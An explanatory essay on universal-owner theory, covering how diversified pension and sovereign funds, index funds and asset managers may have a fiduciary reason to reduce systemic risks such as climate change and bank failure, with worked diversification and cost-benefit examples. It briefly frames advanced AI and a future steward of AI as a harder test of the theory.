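# Universal owners and the fiduciary duty to reduce systemic risk, from pension funds to stewards of advanced AI

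## What a universal owner is, and what a fiduciary owes

A universal owner is an investor whose long-term holdings are broad enough to resemble the whole market. The usual examples are large pension funds and some sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings. Such an investor may own shares in a factory that pollutes a river and also in the brewery downstream that has to clean the water. Economists call the brewery's bill an externality, meaning a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on someone other than those who carry it out. An investor with shares only in the factory can ignore this bill, but a universal owner pays part of it through its shares in the brewery.

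Universal-owner theory builds on that observation. Its supporters hold that such an investor gains by reducing risks to the whole economy, even if this hurts some companies in its portfolio. Some conclude that the investor's fiduciary duties permit or even require it to try to reduce those risks. A fiduciary, such as a pension fund trustee, is legally bound to use power over other people's affairs loyally and carefully for their benefit.

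Climate change has been the theory's main test so far. Advanced AI is a harder test, partly because it may carry a catastrophic risk (mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control) that investors could not avoid through their choice of shares. Some person or body may also one day control advanced AI and be obliged to use that control for the benefit of all people. Such a steward for humanity would be in something like a universal owner's position, because everyone it could harm would also be one of its beneficiaries.

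### How savings reach companies

A hospital worker pays part of her wages into a pension fund. The fund is an asset owner, which means it holds money for its beneficiaries and decides how much of it to put into shares, bonds and property. It may choose the individual shares itself, but it often hires an asset manager, a firm that invests clients' money for a fee. The manager buys companies' shares and bonds. The fund receives the dividends, interest and gains in price, and decades later it pays the worker a pension. She could also buy one of the manager's funds without going through a pension fund.

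A share normally carries a vote at the company's annual meeting, and in a pooled fund the manager usually casts it. *ESG and Asset Manager Capitalism*, a paper on the political power of asset managers, starts from this arrangement (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance). BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the "Big Three" asset managers, hold more than 20% of the average company in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. They hold and vote those shares on behalf of millions of individuals and institutions.

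Much of the money sits in index funds. An index fund buys every company on a published list, usually in proportion to its market value, rather than trying to pick winners. The idea came out of academic finance in the 1950s and 1960s. Harry Markowitz and William Sharpe worked out why an investor who cares about risk as well as return should hold a broad slice of the market. Eugene Fama argued that share prices already reflect public information. If so, experts who charge high fees to beat the market will mostly fail to beat it by enough to justify those fees. Vanguard, which Jack Bogle founded in 1975, became the first firm to offer index funds at scale. *ESG and Asset Manager Capitalism* cites a 2023 estimate that investors hold around a third of equity (shares) passively. The proportion probably cannot reach 100%, since somebody has to do the research that keeps prices informative, and index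 investors free-ride on it.

An index fund matters to universal owner theory because it cannot sell out of a company that stays in the index, even if the fund's manager thinks the company is reckless.

Some of the owners are very large. Japan's Government Pension Investment Fund (GPIF) managed 314.4 trillion yen at the end of September 2026, according to Jiji Press's *Japan's Public Pension Fund Logs 5.2-T.-Yen Loss in 3rd Quarter* (2026). Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, which invests the country's surplus oil and gas revenue, is the world's largest sovereign wealth fund. NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026) gave its value on the same date as 22,014 billion kroner, which Jornal Económico's *Noruega* (2026) put at 2.3 trillion dollars. Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), the arm of the central bank that runs the fund, reported in *The investments*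 (2026) that at the end of June 72.1% of it was in equities and 25.8% in bonds and other fixed-income assets. The fund held stakes in almost 9,000 companies in late 2025, according to AmCham Norway's *World's largest sovereign wealth fund returns 5.8% amid AI optimism*. BlackRock and Vanguard are larger still, and by early 2025 each managed more than ten trillion dollars.

Those last two firms fit the definition of a universal owner poorly, because most of the gains and losses belong to their clients. Quigley (2019), in *Universal Ownership in the Anthropocene*, proposed calling them "universal managers" and argued that their incentives run against those of the pension funds and endowments that hire them. Hawley (2011), in *Towards a Fiduciary Capitalism Perspective on Business Ethics*, pointed out that sovereign funds like Norway's have no fiduciary obligations as such, though their legal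 mandates give them much the same structure. The theory concerns investors who are both universal owners and fiduciaries. An investor can be a universal owner without being a fiduciary in the strict sense, and many fiduciaries, such as the trustee of a small family trust, are not universal owners.

### What diversification removes, and what it leaves

The case for holding everything rests on a short piece of mathematics, and the same mathematics shows where the protection stops.

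Suppose that the return on each stock has two parts. One part, $m$, is common to the whole market. The other, $e_i$, belongs to company $i$ alone: a failed drug trial, a fraud, a lucky product. Risk that comes from $e_i$ is idiosyncratic risk. Risk that comes from $m$ is systematic risk, which moves the whole market together. Assume that the company-specific parts are unrelated to one another and to the market, and that they all have the same variance (the average squared distance from the mean, a standard measure of how widely returns swing). An investor who puts equal money into $n$ stocks then earns

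$$R = m + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i .$$

Each company-specific part enters with weight $1/n$, so it adds $\sigma_e^2/n^2$ to the variance of the portfolio. There are $n$ of them. Adding them up gives

$$\text{portfolio variance} = \sigma_m^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n},$$

where $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance of the market and $\sigma_e^2$ that of the firm-specific part. As $n$ grows the last term shrinks towards zero, and the market term stays exactly where it was.

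Volatility, the figure investors usually quote, is the square root of variance. If the market's volatility is 16% a year and the firm-specific volatility is 30%, the variances are 0.0256 and 0.09.

| Stocks held | Market variance | Firm-specific variance | Total volatility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0256 | 0.0900 | 34.0% |
| 10 | 0.0256 | 0.0090 | 18.6% |
| 100 | 0.0256 | 0.0009 | 16.3% |
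| 900 | 0.0256 | 0.0001 | 16.0% |

About 78% of the variance in a one-stock portfolio is firm-specific, compared with less than 0.5% in a portfolio of 900 stocks. Most of the reduction comes from the first hundred stocks, after which almost no firm-specific variance remains.

Real portfolios are less uniform. Some companies move with the market more than others do, and firms in the same industry face some of the same risks. Index funds also weight companies by value, so a few giants count for much more than $1/n$. These unequal weights have a fairly small effect on volatility. If a single company made up 7% of the 900-stock portfolio, its own risk would add $0.07^2 \times 0.09$, or about 0.0004, to the variance, and total volatility would rise only to about 16.2%.

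Gordon (2022), in *Systematic Stewardship*, an article on how large funds should use their votes, explains that investors seek the best risk-adjusted return, meaning return weighed against the risk taken to get it. They can diversify away idiosyncratic risk at almost no cost, so markets generally pay them only for bearing systematic risk. Once a fund holds the whole market, buying more companies can't reduce its risk any further. Only lowering the risk of the market itself would do that, and this is the starting point of Gordon's argument for using shareholder influence.

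The third quarter of 2026 was a fair example of systematic risk. Major central banks raised interest rates, which lowered the value of existing bonds because new ones paid more. Jiji Press reported that GPIF lost about 5.2 trillion yen on foreign bonds and 1.4 trillion on Japanese ones, though a stronger yen also contributed. Norway's fund lost 3.5% on its fixed-income investments in the same quarter, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Norway Sovereign Wealth Fund Loses Over $30 Bn in 3rd Quarter* (2026). Spreading money over more bond issuers would not have prevented these losses. Holding other kinds of asset did help somewhat, because a shock that is systematic for one market can be much milder for another. GPIF made 2.9 trillion yen on Japanese shares, and the Norwegian fund's equities rose by 0.5%.

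Systemic risk is the risk that a system on which the economy depends, such as banking or the climate, fails or is badly damaged. It is different from systematic risk, despite the similar name. The familiar example, which Gordon also uses, is the 2008 collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which helped cause losses across the whole market. In the formula, an event that began in one firm's $e_i$ ended up in $m$. In the third quarter of 2026, by contrast, no such system broke. Interest rates rose and bond prices fell, as they normally do when rates rise.

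Systemic failures nearly always produce systematic losses, which is one reason writers in this field often use the two words interchangeably. Gosling (2024), in *Universal Owners and Climate Change*, even misstates the title of Gordon's article as "Systemic Stewardship". The difference matters here because investors can do little about most systematic risk, such as ordinary business cycles, whereas systemic risk often comes from identifiable companies, whose shareholders can try to influence them.

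### Where the idea came from

Urwin's *Pension Funds as Universal Owners* (2011) credits Robert Monks and Nell Minow with first using the term "universal owner" in 1996. Their book on corporate governance, *Watching the Watchers*, contrasted two kinds of shareholder. In a passage that Gordon quotes, they observed that a pension fund can take an interest in vocational education, pollution and retraining. An owner who looks only at one company or industry would call these "unacceptable expenses", because rivals who did not pay for them would have lower costs.

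James Hawley and Andrew Williams turned the remark into a theory. In *The Emergence of Fiduciary Capitalism* (1997), they reported that fiduciary institutions, chiefly pension funds and mutual funds, had come to own over half of the shares in the 1,000 largest US corporations. Early in the twentieth century, the typical large company had many small shareholders with no real control over its managers. By the 1990s, institutions investing for other people had replaced them, and each institution owned part of nearly every big company. Hawley and Williams asked what it could mean to maximise shareholder wealth when shareholders had such broad holdings.

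They gave their answer in 2000, in an article and a book, *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism*. In the article, they wrote that a universal owner "bears the costs of any shortfall in economic efficiency" and benefits from any improvement, so it has reason to care about the performance of the whole economy as well as that of each company. This was a larger claim than Monks and Minow's, and it gave investors an interest in schools, infrastructure and regulation. Gordon reads the book as an agenda for universal owners to take a growing part in making public policy.

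*Universal Ownership* (2011) tried to estimate how large these costs were. Its publishers, the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a UN-backed network of investors, and UNEP FI, the finance initiative of the UN's environment programme, commissioned the research firm Trucost to put a price on environmental damage. Trucost estimated that the damage cost 6.6 trillion dollars worldwide in 2008, equal to 11% of global output. The 3,000 largest listed companies accounted for 2.15 trillion of that, or nearly 7% of their combined revenue. For a portfolio that tracked a standard index of world shares, the damage equalled more than half of the companies' earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation.

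About two thirds of the 2.15 trillion is the cost of greenhouse gas emissions, which Trucost priced at 85 dollars a tonne; at half that price the total would drop to roughly 1.4 trillion. The figures also measure what companies cost the whole world, whereas the theory depends on how much of that cost falls on the investor's other holdings. The report's main example, BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, does little to show this. British pension funds lost money because BP typically made up around 8% of their UK shares. That is largely idiosyncratic risk in an overweight holding, and ordinary diversification would have removed most of it.

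PRI and UNEP FI also extended the term "universal owner" to any large institution with a well-diversified portfolio. According to the report, Hawley and Williams had limited it to institutions with a passive strategy. PRI and UNEP FI urged all large, well-diversified investors to act together to press companies to do less damage and governments to make polluters pay.

Urwin, writing in the same year, by contrast defined a universal owner as an asset owner that recognises its position and adapts its conduct to it. Few owners met that test, among them the Norwegian fund, the Californian pension fund CalPERS and a handful of others that had made statements in that spirit. This definition includes the behaviour, but whether broad ownership leads investors to behave this way is disputed. It is safer to define universal owners by what they hold and leave their conduct as an open question.

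### What a fiduciary owes

Urwin thought the approach was easy to reconcile with fiduciary duty because its motive is purely financial. Whether he is right depends on what the duty requires. Pension trustees in common-law countries owe some version of loyalty, prudence and impartiality, though the details vary by country and type of fund. Asset managers owe similar duties to their clients.

The duty of loyalty requires a trustee to act only for the beneficiaries. A trustee who sells her own office building to the fund breaches the duty even if the price is fair, because she stood on both sides of the sale. A trustee also cannot give up part of the members' pensions to save a forest simply because saving it would be admirable. Private pension plans in the United States come under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which has an "exclusive benefit" standard that Gordon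 describes as resisting any trade of the members' economic benefits for other social values. Proponents of universal-owner theory try to stay within this limit by arguing that reducing systemic risk leaves the members' own portfolio better off overall.

Prudence is the duty to invest with care and skill. Courts judge it by what the fiduciary knew and did at the time rather than by the result, so a careful decision that turns out badly is not a breach. Under older trust law, courts tended to judge investments one by one, and a trustee could have to answer for a single bad purchase even in a year when the fund as a whole did well. The modern approach, taken by the Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994, a model law that most American states have adopted, is to judge prudence across the portfolio. This follows from the mathematics of diversification. Shares in a start-up would be a reckless investment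 for all of a widow's savings but may be sensible as a thousandth of a large fund. Gosling calls this portfolio-level view well established, including in case law, but considers the step from there to managing systemic risks much less developed. That step can involve asking a company to lose money on purpose, which goes further than accepting that one holding may lose money for the good of the whole portfolio.

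The duty of impartiality applies when beneficiaries' interests differ, as they always do in a pension fund. A retired member of 80 wants secure payments now, while a member of 25 will not draw a pension until the 2060s and can wait out a bad decade. The trustees must give due weight to both, though they need not treat them identically. Urwin counts this fairness between generations among the core principles of a universal owner. It matters because slow-building risks fall mostly on the young. If the fund takes high dividends today from companies whose activities will cause damage in 2060, the older member gains at the younger one's expense. But if it gives up returns today to prevent that damage, the older member shares the cost and will probably not live to see the benefit.

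## Why owning the whole market gives an investor a reason to reduce harm

Trustees who owe loyalty and prudence need a financial reason to press a company to do less harm. Universal-owner theory offers two. The return argument is that a portfolio earns more on average when the companies in it stop damaging each other. The risk argument is that the portfolio becomes less risky, which can be worth having even if it then earns slightly less. Writers on universal ownership often conflate the two, but they need different evidence, and one can justify an intervention when the other does not.

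### The return argument

Suppose the factory could stop polluting the river at a cost of $10 million, and that this would save the brewery and other companies downstream $15 million. An investor with shares only in the factory would lose money. An investor who owns 4% of every company would lose $400,000 through the factory and gain $600,000 through the others. That is a net gain of $200,000, so this investor should be willing to spend up to that amount to get the factory to change.

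More generally, let $s$ be the share that the owner holds of every company, $B$ the benefit to the other companies, $L$ the loss to the target and $C$ what the owner spends on intervening. The owner gains when

$$s\,(B - L) > C .$$

$B$ includes only money that reaches companies the owner holds. If people fall ill after swimming in the river, their illness affects $B$ only to the extent that it costs those companies money.

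The size of the holding has no effect on whether $B$ exceeds $L$, because $s$ multiplies both. A hospital worker with $500 in an index fund has the same interest in a clean river, dollar for dollar, as the largest pension fund. Size matters because of $C$. If it costs $100,000 to persuade the factory, intervening pays for anyone who owns more than 2% of each company and for nobody smaller. (Two investors with 4% each would both gain by doing it, and each would gain more if the other one paid.)

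The condition also assumes that the investor owns equal stakes in the factory and the companies downstream. An investor with 1% of the factory and 4% of the downstream companies would favour the clean-up even if it cost the factory $30 million, because the investor would lose $300,000 and gain $600,000. But the factory and the downstream companies together would be $15 million worse off. Only an investor whose holdings resemble the whole market has a financial interest in maximising the companies' total value.

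Hansen and Lott (1996) gave an early model of this in *Externalities and Corporate Objectives in a World with Diversified Shareholder/Consumers*. They argued that if companies impose costs on one another, diversified shareholders want managers to maximise the value of the whole portfolio rather than the value of each company. They also measured how far the same investors owned companies that were likely to affect each other, and tested whether merger offers varied with that overlap. Mergers are a useful test because an investor who owns both the buyer and the target cares much less about the price, since anything the buyer overpays goes to the target's shareholders, including that investor.

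Their model counts any effect of one company on another's value, including effects that work through prices, and this creates a problem for the argument. Suppose an airline cuts its fares, earns $10 million more and takes $30 million of profit from its rivals. Passengers are better off, but an owner of all the airlines loses $20 million, so stopping the fare cut passes the test because $B$ is 30 and $L$ is 10. Bartlett and Bubb (2023) consider this a decisive objection to portfolio value as a goal for companies in *Corporate Social Responsibility through Shareholder Governance*. They argue that only a small part of a harm like pollution shows up in a portfolio's value, whereas competitors' lost business shows up clearly, so companies that served the portfolio would have a stronger motive to avoid competing than to stop polluting.

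Gordon replies that his proposal avoids the problem because a financial crisis or a climate disaster hurts workers and consumers along with shareholders, so everyone gains when investors help to prevent one. That seems right for those harms, but the condition above doesn't determine which harms an investor chooses to work on. An owner who followed that condition alone would have as good a reason to soften competition between airlines as to clean up a river, so competition law, or some limit on what the owner may aim at, has to rule out softening competition.

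### Condon's calculation

The best-known worked example comes from Condon (2021), in *Externalities and the Common Owner*, and it concerns BlackRock and two oil companies. Suppose BlackRock forces Exxon and Chevron each to cut emissions by 40%, and that each company's share price falls by 20% as a result. BlackRock's holdings lose $6.3 billion. (That implies a stake of about $31.5 billion in the two companies together.)

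To estimate the benefit, Condon used DICE, a model by the economist William Nordhaus that links emissions, temperature and economic output. She ran it once on a business-as-usual path and once with 1% of industrial emissions removed every year until 2100. She then added up the difference in climate damage over 100 years, discounted it at 7% a year, and estimated that $9.7 billion of it would fall on BlackRock's portfolio. So the portfolio gains $3.4 billion before the cost of intervening, and it would still break even if the two share prices fell by 31% instead of 20%.

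Condon calls this an oversimplification, and the estimate of the loss is more solid than the estimate of the gain. The loss depends on a guess about share prices, but BlackRock would bear it soon and could measure it. The gain depends on a model of the world economy over a century and on the assumption that climate damage reduces companies' cash flows in proportion. It also requires that rivals don't produce the oil that Exxon and Chevron leave in the ground. The gain is also very sensitive to the discount rate, though the calculation is cautious on that point. At 7%, a dollar of damage 50 years from now counts for about three cents today, while at 4% it would count for 14 cents.

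The example does show that a diversified investor can rationally want a company it owns to be worth less. Norway's fund has reasoned similarly. In a passage from its 2025 climate action plan that Gosling quotes, NBIM observed that emissions by some companies may harm others in the portfolio. It said the fund would lose more if governments delayed climate policy than if the world stayed on a path to 2°C of warming.

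Condon also used the return argument to explain how investors already behave. Large institutions had been pressing oil companies for emissions targets and climate disclosure, usually arguing that these measures were good for the company. She doubted that this fully explained their behaviour. Index funds were among the most vocal in asking for disclosure, although they cannot sell the shares and gain little from a more accurate price for one company. Shareholders with concentrated stakes, who should have been the keenest if the measures helped the company, seemed to support them less. Both observations fit a portfolio motive, but they also fit the explanation that asset managers wanted to please clients who care about the climate. Gosling reports that the legal scholar Dorothy Lund interprets the behaviour of the Big Three in that second way.

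### The risk argument

Suppose instead that an intervention does nothing for average returns but makes the market less volatile. Whether that is worth anything depends on how much the investor dislikes risk. A standard way to put a number on it is the certainty-equivalent return, the riskless return that the investor would find exactly as attractive as the risky one:

$$\text{certainty equivalent} = \mu - \frac{a}{2}\,\sigma^2 ,$$

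where $\mu$ is the expected return, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $a$ the investor's risk aversion. Take an expected return of 7% and a risk aversion of 3. With volatility at 18%, the variance is 0.0324 and the certainty equivalent is about 2.1%. If volatility falls to 16%, the variance is 0.0256 and the certainty equivalent rises to about 3.2%. The calmer market is worth roughly one percentage point of return a year, so this investor would accept an expected return of 6% instead of 7% in order to get it.

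An investor with a risk aversion of 1 would give up only a third of a point for the same change, and one indifferent to risk would give up nothing. The return argument, by contrast, applies to any investor who prefers more money to less. A fall from 18% to 16% would also remove about a fifth of the market's variance, far more than one vote at one company could normally achieve.

Gordon's case for "systematic stewardship", the use of shareholder votes and influence to lower systematic risk, rests on this kind of trade. He first observes that an index fund gains little by improving a single company. If Burger King becomes better run, it will probably take customers from McDonald's, and the fund owns both. The fund also can't protect itself by selling the shares of the worst polluters, because losses across the rest of its portfolio would far exceed what it saved. Finance models usually treat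 the risk of the whole market as a given, but Gordon's central claim is that investors can reduce some of it.

He names climate change, financial instability and, more tentatively, social instability as targets. Social instability comes partly from diversification itself. Shareholders who own hundreds of companies can tolerate a few failures, so they favour focused companies that take risks and cut jobs quickly when business changes. Employees can't spread their risk over hundreds of jobs, and if enough of them come to resent the arrangement, the political backlash could damage the whole market.

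Better schools might well raise returns across the portfolio, but Gordon leaves out education and infrastructure because governments make the decisions about them and fund managers have no special ability to judge those decisions. His agenda is therefore much narrower than Hawley and Williams's picture of an investor with a stake in every public policy that affects growth.

### The activist and the bank

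Gordon's clearest example is a large bank in which an activist investor buys a stake, proposes new directors and pushes for greater risks in pursuit of higher returns. At most companies, a diversified shareholder, such as an index fund, would welcome this, because one failure hardly affects its portfolio and riskier strategies tend to return more on average. But if the bank is big enough to bring down others and the gamble fails, the activist loses its stake in the bank, while the index fund loses on nearly everything it owns. In the last financial crisis, the S&P 500 fell 57% between October 2007 and March 2009, and shareholders lost nearly $8 trillion.

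Gordon concludes that a fund may do best to vote with a bank's managers and against an activist, even if the activist's plan would make the bank more valuable. He also thinks funds should watch banks on their own initiative. On climate change, they can mostly wait for campaigning shareholders to bring proposals and then decide how to vote. But activists at banks usually profit from more risk, so funds cannot count on them to propose reducing it.

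This is a stronger example than an oil company, because the failure of a single bank really can shake the whole market, while no single oil company's emissions can. It also shows that the risk and return arguments often point the same way in practice. Suppose the market returns 8% on average in an ordinary year, with volatility of 15%, and that every year carries a 2% chance of a crash in which shares lose 40%. Halving the chance of a crash has two effects:

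| Yearly chance of a crash | Expected return | Volatility | Certainty equivalent (risk aversion 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 7.04% | 16.3% | 3.06% |
| 1% | 7.52% | 15.7% | 3.84% |

The investor is better off by nearly 0.8 of a percentage point, and about 60% of that comes from the higher average. If anything, the formula undervalues the change, because variance counts surprising gains and losses equally, while most savers worry more about a crash.

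The arguments from expected return and from risk can support different conclusions when safety has a running cost. A bank that borrows less may earn lower profits every year, including the many years in which there would have been no crisis. If those lost profits exceed the average losses that the caution prevents, expected returns fall, and only the risk argument can justify borrowing less. Gordon accepts that reducing systematic risk may mean giving up some expected return.

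Gordon also points out in a footnote that Condon's example, strictly speaking, shows an improvement in expected returns, not a reduction in systematic risk. He is correct, since the calculation compares two estimates of damage and does not include variance. An argument about risk would need the separate claim that lower emissions also narrow the range of possible outcomes. Gordon thinks there is good reason to expect this, because ice sheets and ocean currents may change abruptly and irreversibly.

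Keeping the two apart also helps with a piece of jargon. Jon Lukomnik and James Hawley call efforts to reduce market-wide risks "beta activism". Beta measures how strongly a share moves with the market:

$$\beta_i = \frac{\text{covariance of share } i \text{ with the market}}{\text{variance of the market}} .$$

Gosling objects that the term makes little sense. The market's covariance with itself is its variance, so its beta is always 1, and activism cannot improve it. He says people must mean either raising the extra return that the whole market pays for risk or making the market portfolio less risky. The first is a version of the return argument, and the second is the risk argument.

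Lukomnik and Hawley expect share prices across the whole market to rise, or "re-rate", when investors come to see the market as safer. The effect can be large. If dividends grow by 3% a year and investors start to accept a return of 6.5% instead of 7%, the standard formula for valuing a stream of growing dividends gives a price rise of about 14%. But the higher price mainly benefits people who already own shares. A 25-year-old who will buy shares for the next 40 years gets a safer market but has to pay more for those shares.

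### How this differs from ethical investing

The argument so far rests on profit and doesn't require anyone to care about the river. Condon describes the investors in her account as pursuing profit "unrelated to any personal moral agenda", and Gordon draws the same contrast with socially responsible investing, in which people accept lower returns for some social good. An ethical investor might refuse to own a tobacco company however well it performed. Under the theory, a universal owner would press that company to change only if smoking cost the rest of the portfolio more than it earned the company.

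Stakeholder governance is a different idea, about whom a company should serve. Magill, Quinzii and Rochet (2015), in *A Theory of the Stakeholder Corporation*, argue that large firms underinvest in preventing accidents and failures because shareholders do not bear the costs that fall on workers and customers. They suggest instructing firms to maximise the total welfare of shareholders, workers and customers. A universal owner still puts shareholders first, but as owners of many companies at once. One practical advantage of the universal owner's goal is that it can be expressed as a single number. Bartlett and Bubb complain that stakeholder theorists have never agreed on how managers should trade one group's interests against another's, which leaves managers free to please themselves.

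Bartlett and Bubb prefer enlightened shareholder value, the idea that a company which treats its workers, customers and neighbours decently will usually earn more in the long run. Many investors who talk about climate risk mean only this. The idea does not depend on universal ownership, because the company itself earns more.

*Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) presents the view most easily confused with universal ownership. Hart and Zingales start from Milton Friedman's claim that companies should make money and leave individuals to do good with the proceeds. They say this works for charity, since a shareholder can donate her dividends as well as the company could, but fails when the harm is part of how the company makes its profit. If a shop sells the high-capacity magazines that mass killers use, stopping the sales is cheaper for its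 owners than trying to undo the damage by giving their dividends to gun-control campaigns. Hart and Zingales also ask why a person who would spend $100 of her own money to prevent $120 of pollution would not want her company to do the same.

Their model looks very like the universal owner's sum, which may be why the two get mixed up. Put the figures in millions, so that a factory can spend $100 million to prevent $120 million of harm. Let $\lambda$ (lambda) be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a shareholder places on harm to other people when she votes. She votes for the clean-up if

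$$\lambda \times 120 > 100 .$$

Now let $\varphi$ (phi) be the fraction of the harm that falls on other companies in a universal owner's portfolio. The universal owner favours the clean-up if

$$\varphi \times 120 > 100 .$$

In both cases the number has to exceed about 0.83, but $\lambda$ measures how much shareholders care about harm to others, while $\varphi$ measures their own exposure to the harm. Hart and Zingales assume that the pollution does not affect shareholders directly, so $\varphi$ is zero in their model. Universal-owner theory in its pure form sets $\lambda$ to zero. A fund needs economic analysis to estimate $\varphi$, but to learn $\lambda$ it would have to ask its members what they value. Hart and Zingales recommend letting shareholders vote.

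The same factory gives a different answer under each of these views:

| View | When the factory should spend $100 million to prevent $120 million of harm |
| --- | --- |
| Enlightened shareholder value | If the factory itself gets back more than $100 million in the long run |
| Universal ownership (return argument) | If more than $100 million of the harm would fall on other companies in the portfolio |
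| Shareholder welfare | If shareholders put a weight of more than 0.83 on harm to others |
| Stakeholder governance | If more than $100 million of the harm would fall on the factory's workers, customers and other stakeholders |
| Ethical investing | If the investor's principles forbid this kind of harm |

Investors may hold several of these views at once. The distinction matters mostly because of the law. According to Gosling, most countries do not allow fiduciaries to give up risk-adjusted returns for environmental or social goals unless clients or beneficiaries have clearly told them to. A purely financial argument needs no such instruction, which Gosling notes makes it attractive to investors who already wanted to act for other reasons. Lukomnik and Hawley's examples of systemic risks include climate change, antibiotic resistance, artificial intelligence, gender diversity and mining safety.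 Some critics on the political right see the theory as a Trojan horse for progressive causes. A fair answer is to calculate separately what a portfolio would gain from reducing each risk. Calling a risk systemic does not show that there would be a gain, and the results for mining safety and climate change seem unlikely to be the same.

### From an interest to a duty

Even a clear financial interest does not by itself create a duty. Pension funds would also gain from lower taxes on company profits, but few people would say that a trustee who doesn't campaign for tax cuts has breached her duty.

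Gosling sets out universal-owner theory as two propositions, each with its own test. The first is that asset owners should use their influence to reduce market-wide risks when the portfolio gains more than the affected companies lose, after the cost of acting. The corresponding value test is whether the goal has a credible, evidence-based route to a better risk-adjusted return on the portfolio. The second proposition is that asset owners can reduce these risks. The corresponding efficacy test is whether investors have the means to help reach the goal without exposing their clients to excessive costs and risks. Gosling applies both tests to asset owners such as pension funds, since asset managers mainly carry out owners' mandates.

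Gordon goes further towards a duty. He calls systematic stewardship an obligation to beneficiaries, and he writes that pension managers who ignore systematic risk when they engage with companies fall short of maximising risk-adjusted returns. Perhaps they do, but courts ask whether a fiduciary took reasonable care, and a careful trustee can fall short of the maximum. To get from the investor's interest to a legal duty, all of the following have to be true:

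1. The investor's holdings are so broad and long-lasting that it cannot escape the harm by selling.
2. The goal passes the value test: the portfolio gains more in return, or in reduced risk, than it loses through the companies that have to change.
3. The goal passes the efficacy test: the investor can make enough difference to justify what it spends.
4. What is good for the portfolio is good for the beneficiaries, including those of different ages and those who have more at stake than their pensions.
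5. The law allows a fiduciary to use its influence in a way that lowers the value of one holding for the sake of the others.
6. The directors of the target company may lawfully do what the investor wants, or the investor has some other route, such as supporting regulation.
7. The case for acting is so strong that no reasonable fiduciary in the same position would decide to do nothing.

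## How much of a social harm a portfolio bears

When a factory does $120 million of harm, part of it falls on other companies in a universal owner's portfolio, and the rest falls on people and businesses in which the owner has no stake. Let $H$ be the whole harm, $L$ what the factory would lose by preventing it, and $\varphi$, once more, the fraction of the harm that lands on the portfolio. Prevention makes society better off when $H > L$. Before the cost of intervening, it makes the portfolio better off only when

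$$\varphi H > L .$$

Suppose $\varphi$ is 0.1. A universal owner then gains from a clean-up that costs the factory $5 million and loses from one that costs $50 million, although the $50 million clean-up would leave society $70 million better off. Many social harms are bad for the portfolio only in the sense that $\varphi$ is above zero, and some raise profits.

### The value test and the 1.5°C goal

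A goal passes Gosling's value test if it would credibly improve the portfolio's risk-adjusted return. He applies the test to the climate target that most investor alliances had adopted, which is to limit warming to 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels with little or no overshoot. His evidence runs to mid-2024.

The effect on economic output is the easier part to estimate. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, compared studies of different levels of warming. In these studies, keeping warming below 2°C instead of 3°C, roughly the level expected under current policies, raised world output in 2100 by between 2% and 13%. Lowering warming from 2°C to 1.5°C added less than 5%, with a median of about 2%.

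Share values are harder to model, and results vary widely. Several studies by investment firms found that stricter limits on warming would make a diversified portfolio worth less. NBIM, for example, once estimated that the costs of moving to a low-carbon economy would take 1% off its portfolio in a 3°C world, 4% in a 2°C world and 8% in a 1.5°C world. It put the loss from physical damage at only 4%, even with about 4°C of warming. Gosling agrees with critics from the actuarial profession and the University of Exeter that such results are complacent. A study by actuaries and the consultancy Ortec Finance implied that a portfolio would be worth over a third less in a 4°C world than in an orderly 2°C one.

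There is more agreement on the point at which limiting warming further adds little to a portfolio's value. In a 2024 model by Rebonato and colleagues, the portfolio was worth 27% more at 2°C than at 3.3°C, but only about 4% more at 2°C than at 2.5°C. The cost of cutting emissions comes early, while most of the avoided damage comes late, so once investors discount the future, the costs and benefits of going from 2.5°C to 2°C roughly cancel.

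Climate tipping points might still justify the stricter goal on grounds of risk. These are levels of warming that trigger self-reinforcing, irreversible changes. Gosling points out that a tipping point matters to a financial fiduciary only if it is close, fast, severe and likely to affect companies' cash flows. The collapse of the Greenland ice sheet would raise sea levels by about seven metres, but probably over at least 1,000 years. One review identified 16 possible tipping points, eight of which might be crossed below 2°C and take effect within 500 years. Some of those eight, such as the death of coral reefs, have no obvious link to share prices. A collapse of the Atlantic current system that warms northern Europe would matter a great deal to investors, but scientists are deeply uncertain about when it might happen and how quickly.

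A fund that arranges its investments around keeping warming within 1.5°C may also lose money if governments move too slowly to meet that goal. Fewer than 5% of the climate scientists who answered a poll by the journal *Nature* expected the world to stay within that limit.

Gosling concludes that the 1.5°C goal does not clearly pass, though a trustee could decide in good faith that it does. He finds it much easier to justify trying to avoid 3°C or more, because warming on that scale would probably damage portfolios within current members' lifetimes. At uncontrolled levels of warming, he writes, the distinction between what is good for society and what is good for investors "becomes moot". He seems right that both should want to limit warming, but it doesn't follow that both should be willing to pay the same amount to do so.

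### Harms that barely reach a share price

DuPont's production of Teflon is an example of a harm with a low $\varphi$. Gordon describes research by Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales, who used documents from court cases to reconstruct the company's decision. DuPont chose a cheaper process that polluted, although it knew that the pollution endangered local people's health and that preventing the harm would cost much less than the harm itself. The choice was probably profitable in expectation, because detection and a costly lawsuit both seemed unlikely. Society would clearly have gained from the safer process. But most of the harm was illness in the surrounding community, and other companies would have borne it only through costs such as sick leave and insurance claims. A universal owner might have gained by stopping DuPont, but only if prevention was very cheap.

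Climate change affects far more companies, but a portfolio still bears only part of the harm. Tallarita (2023), in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, examines the view that investors should maximise the value of their whole portfolio, even at the expense of some companies in it. He argues that large companies can protect themselves in ways that do nothing for anyone else. A multinational can move production to a cooler country, move its offices away from the coast or install better cooling, while people who live near its original sites still face the floods and the heat. If one climate measure protects large companies and another protects consumers and small firms, the portfolio's owner has a financial reason to prefer the first.

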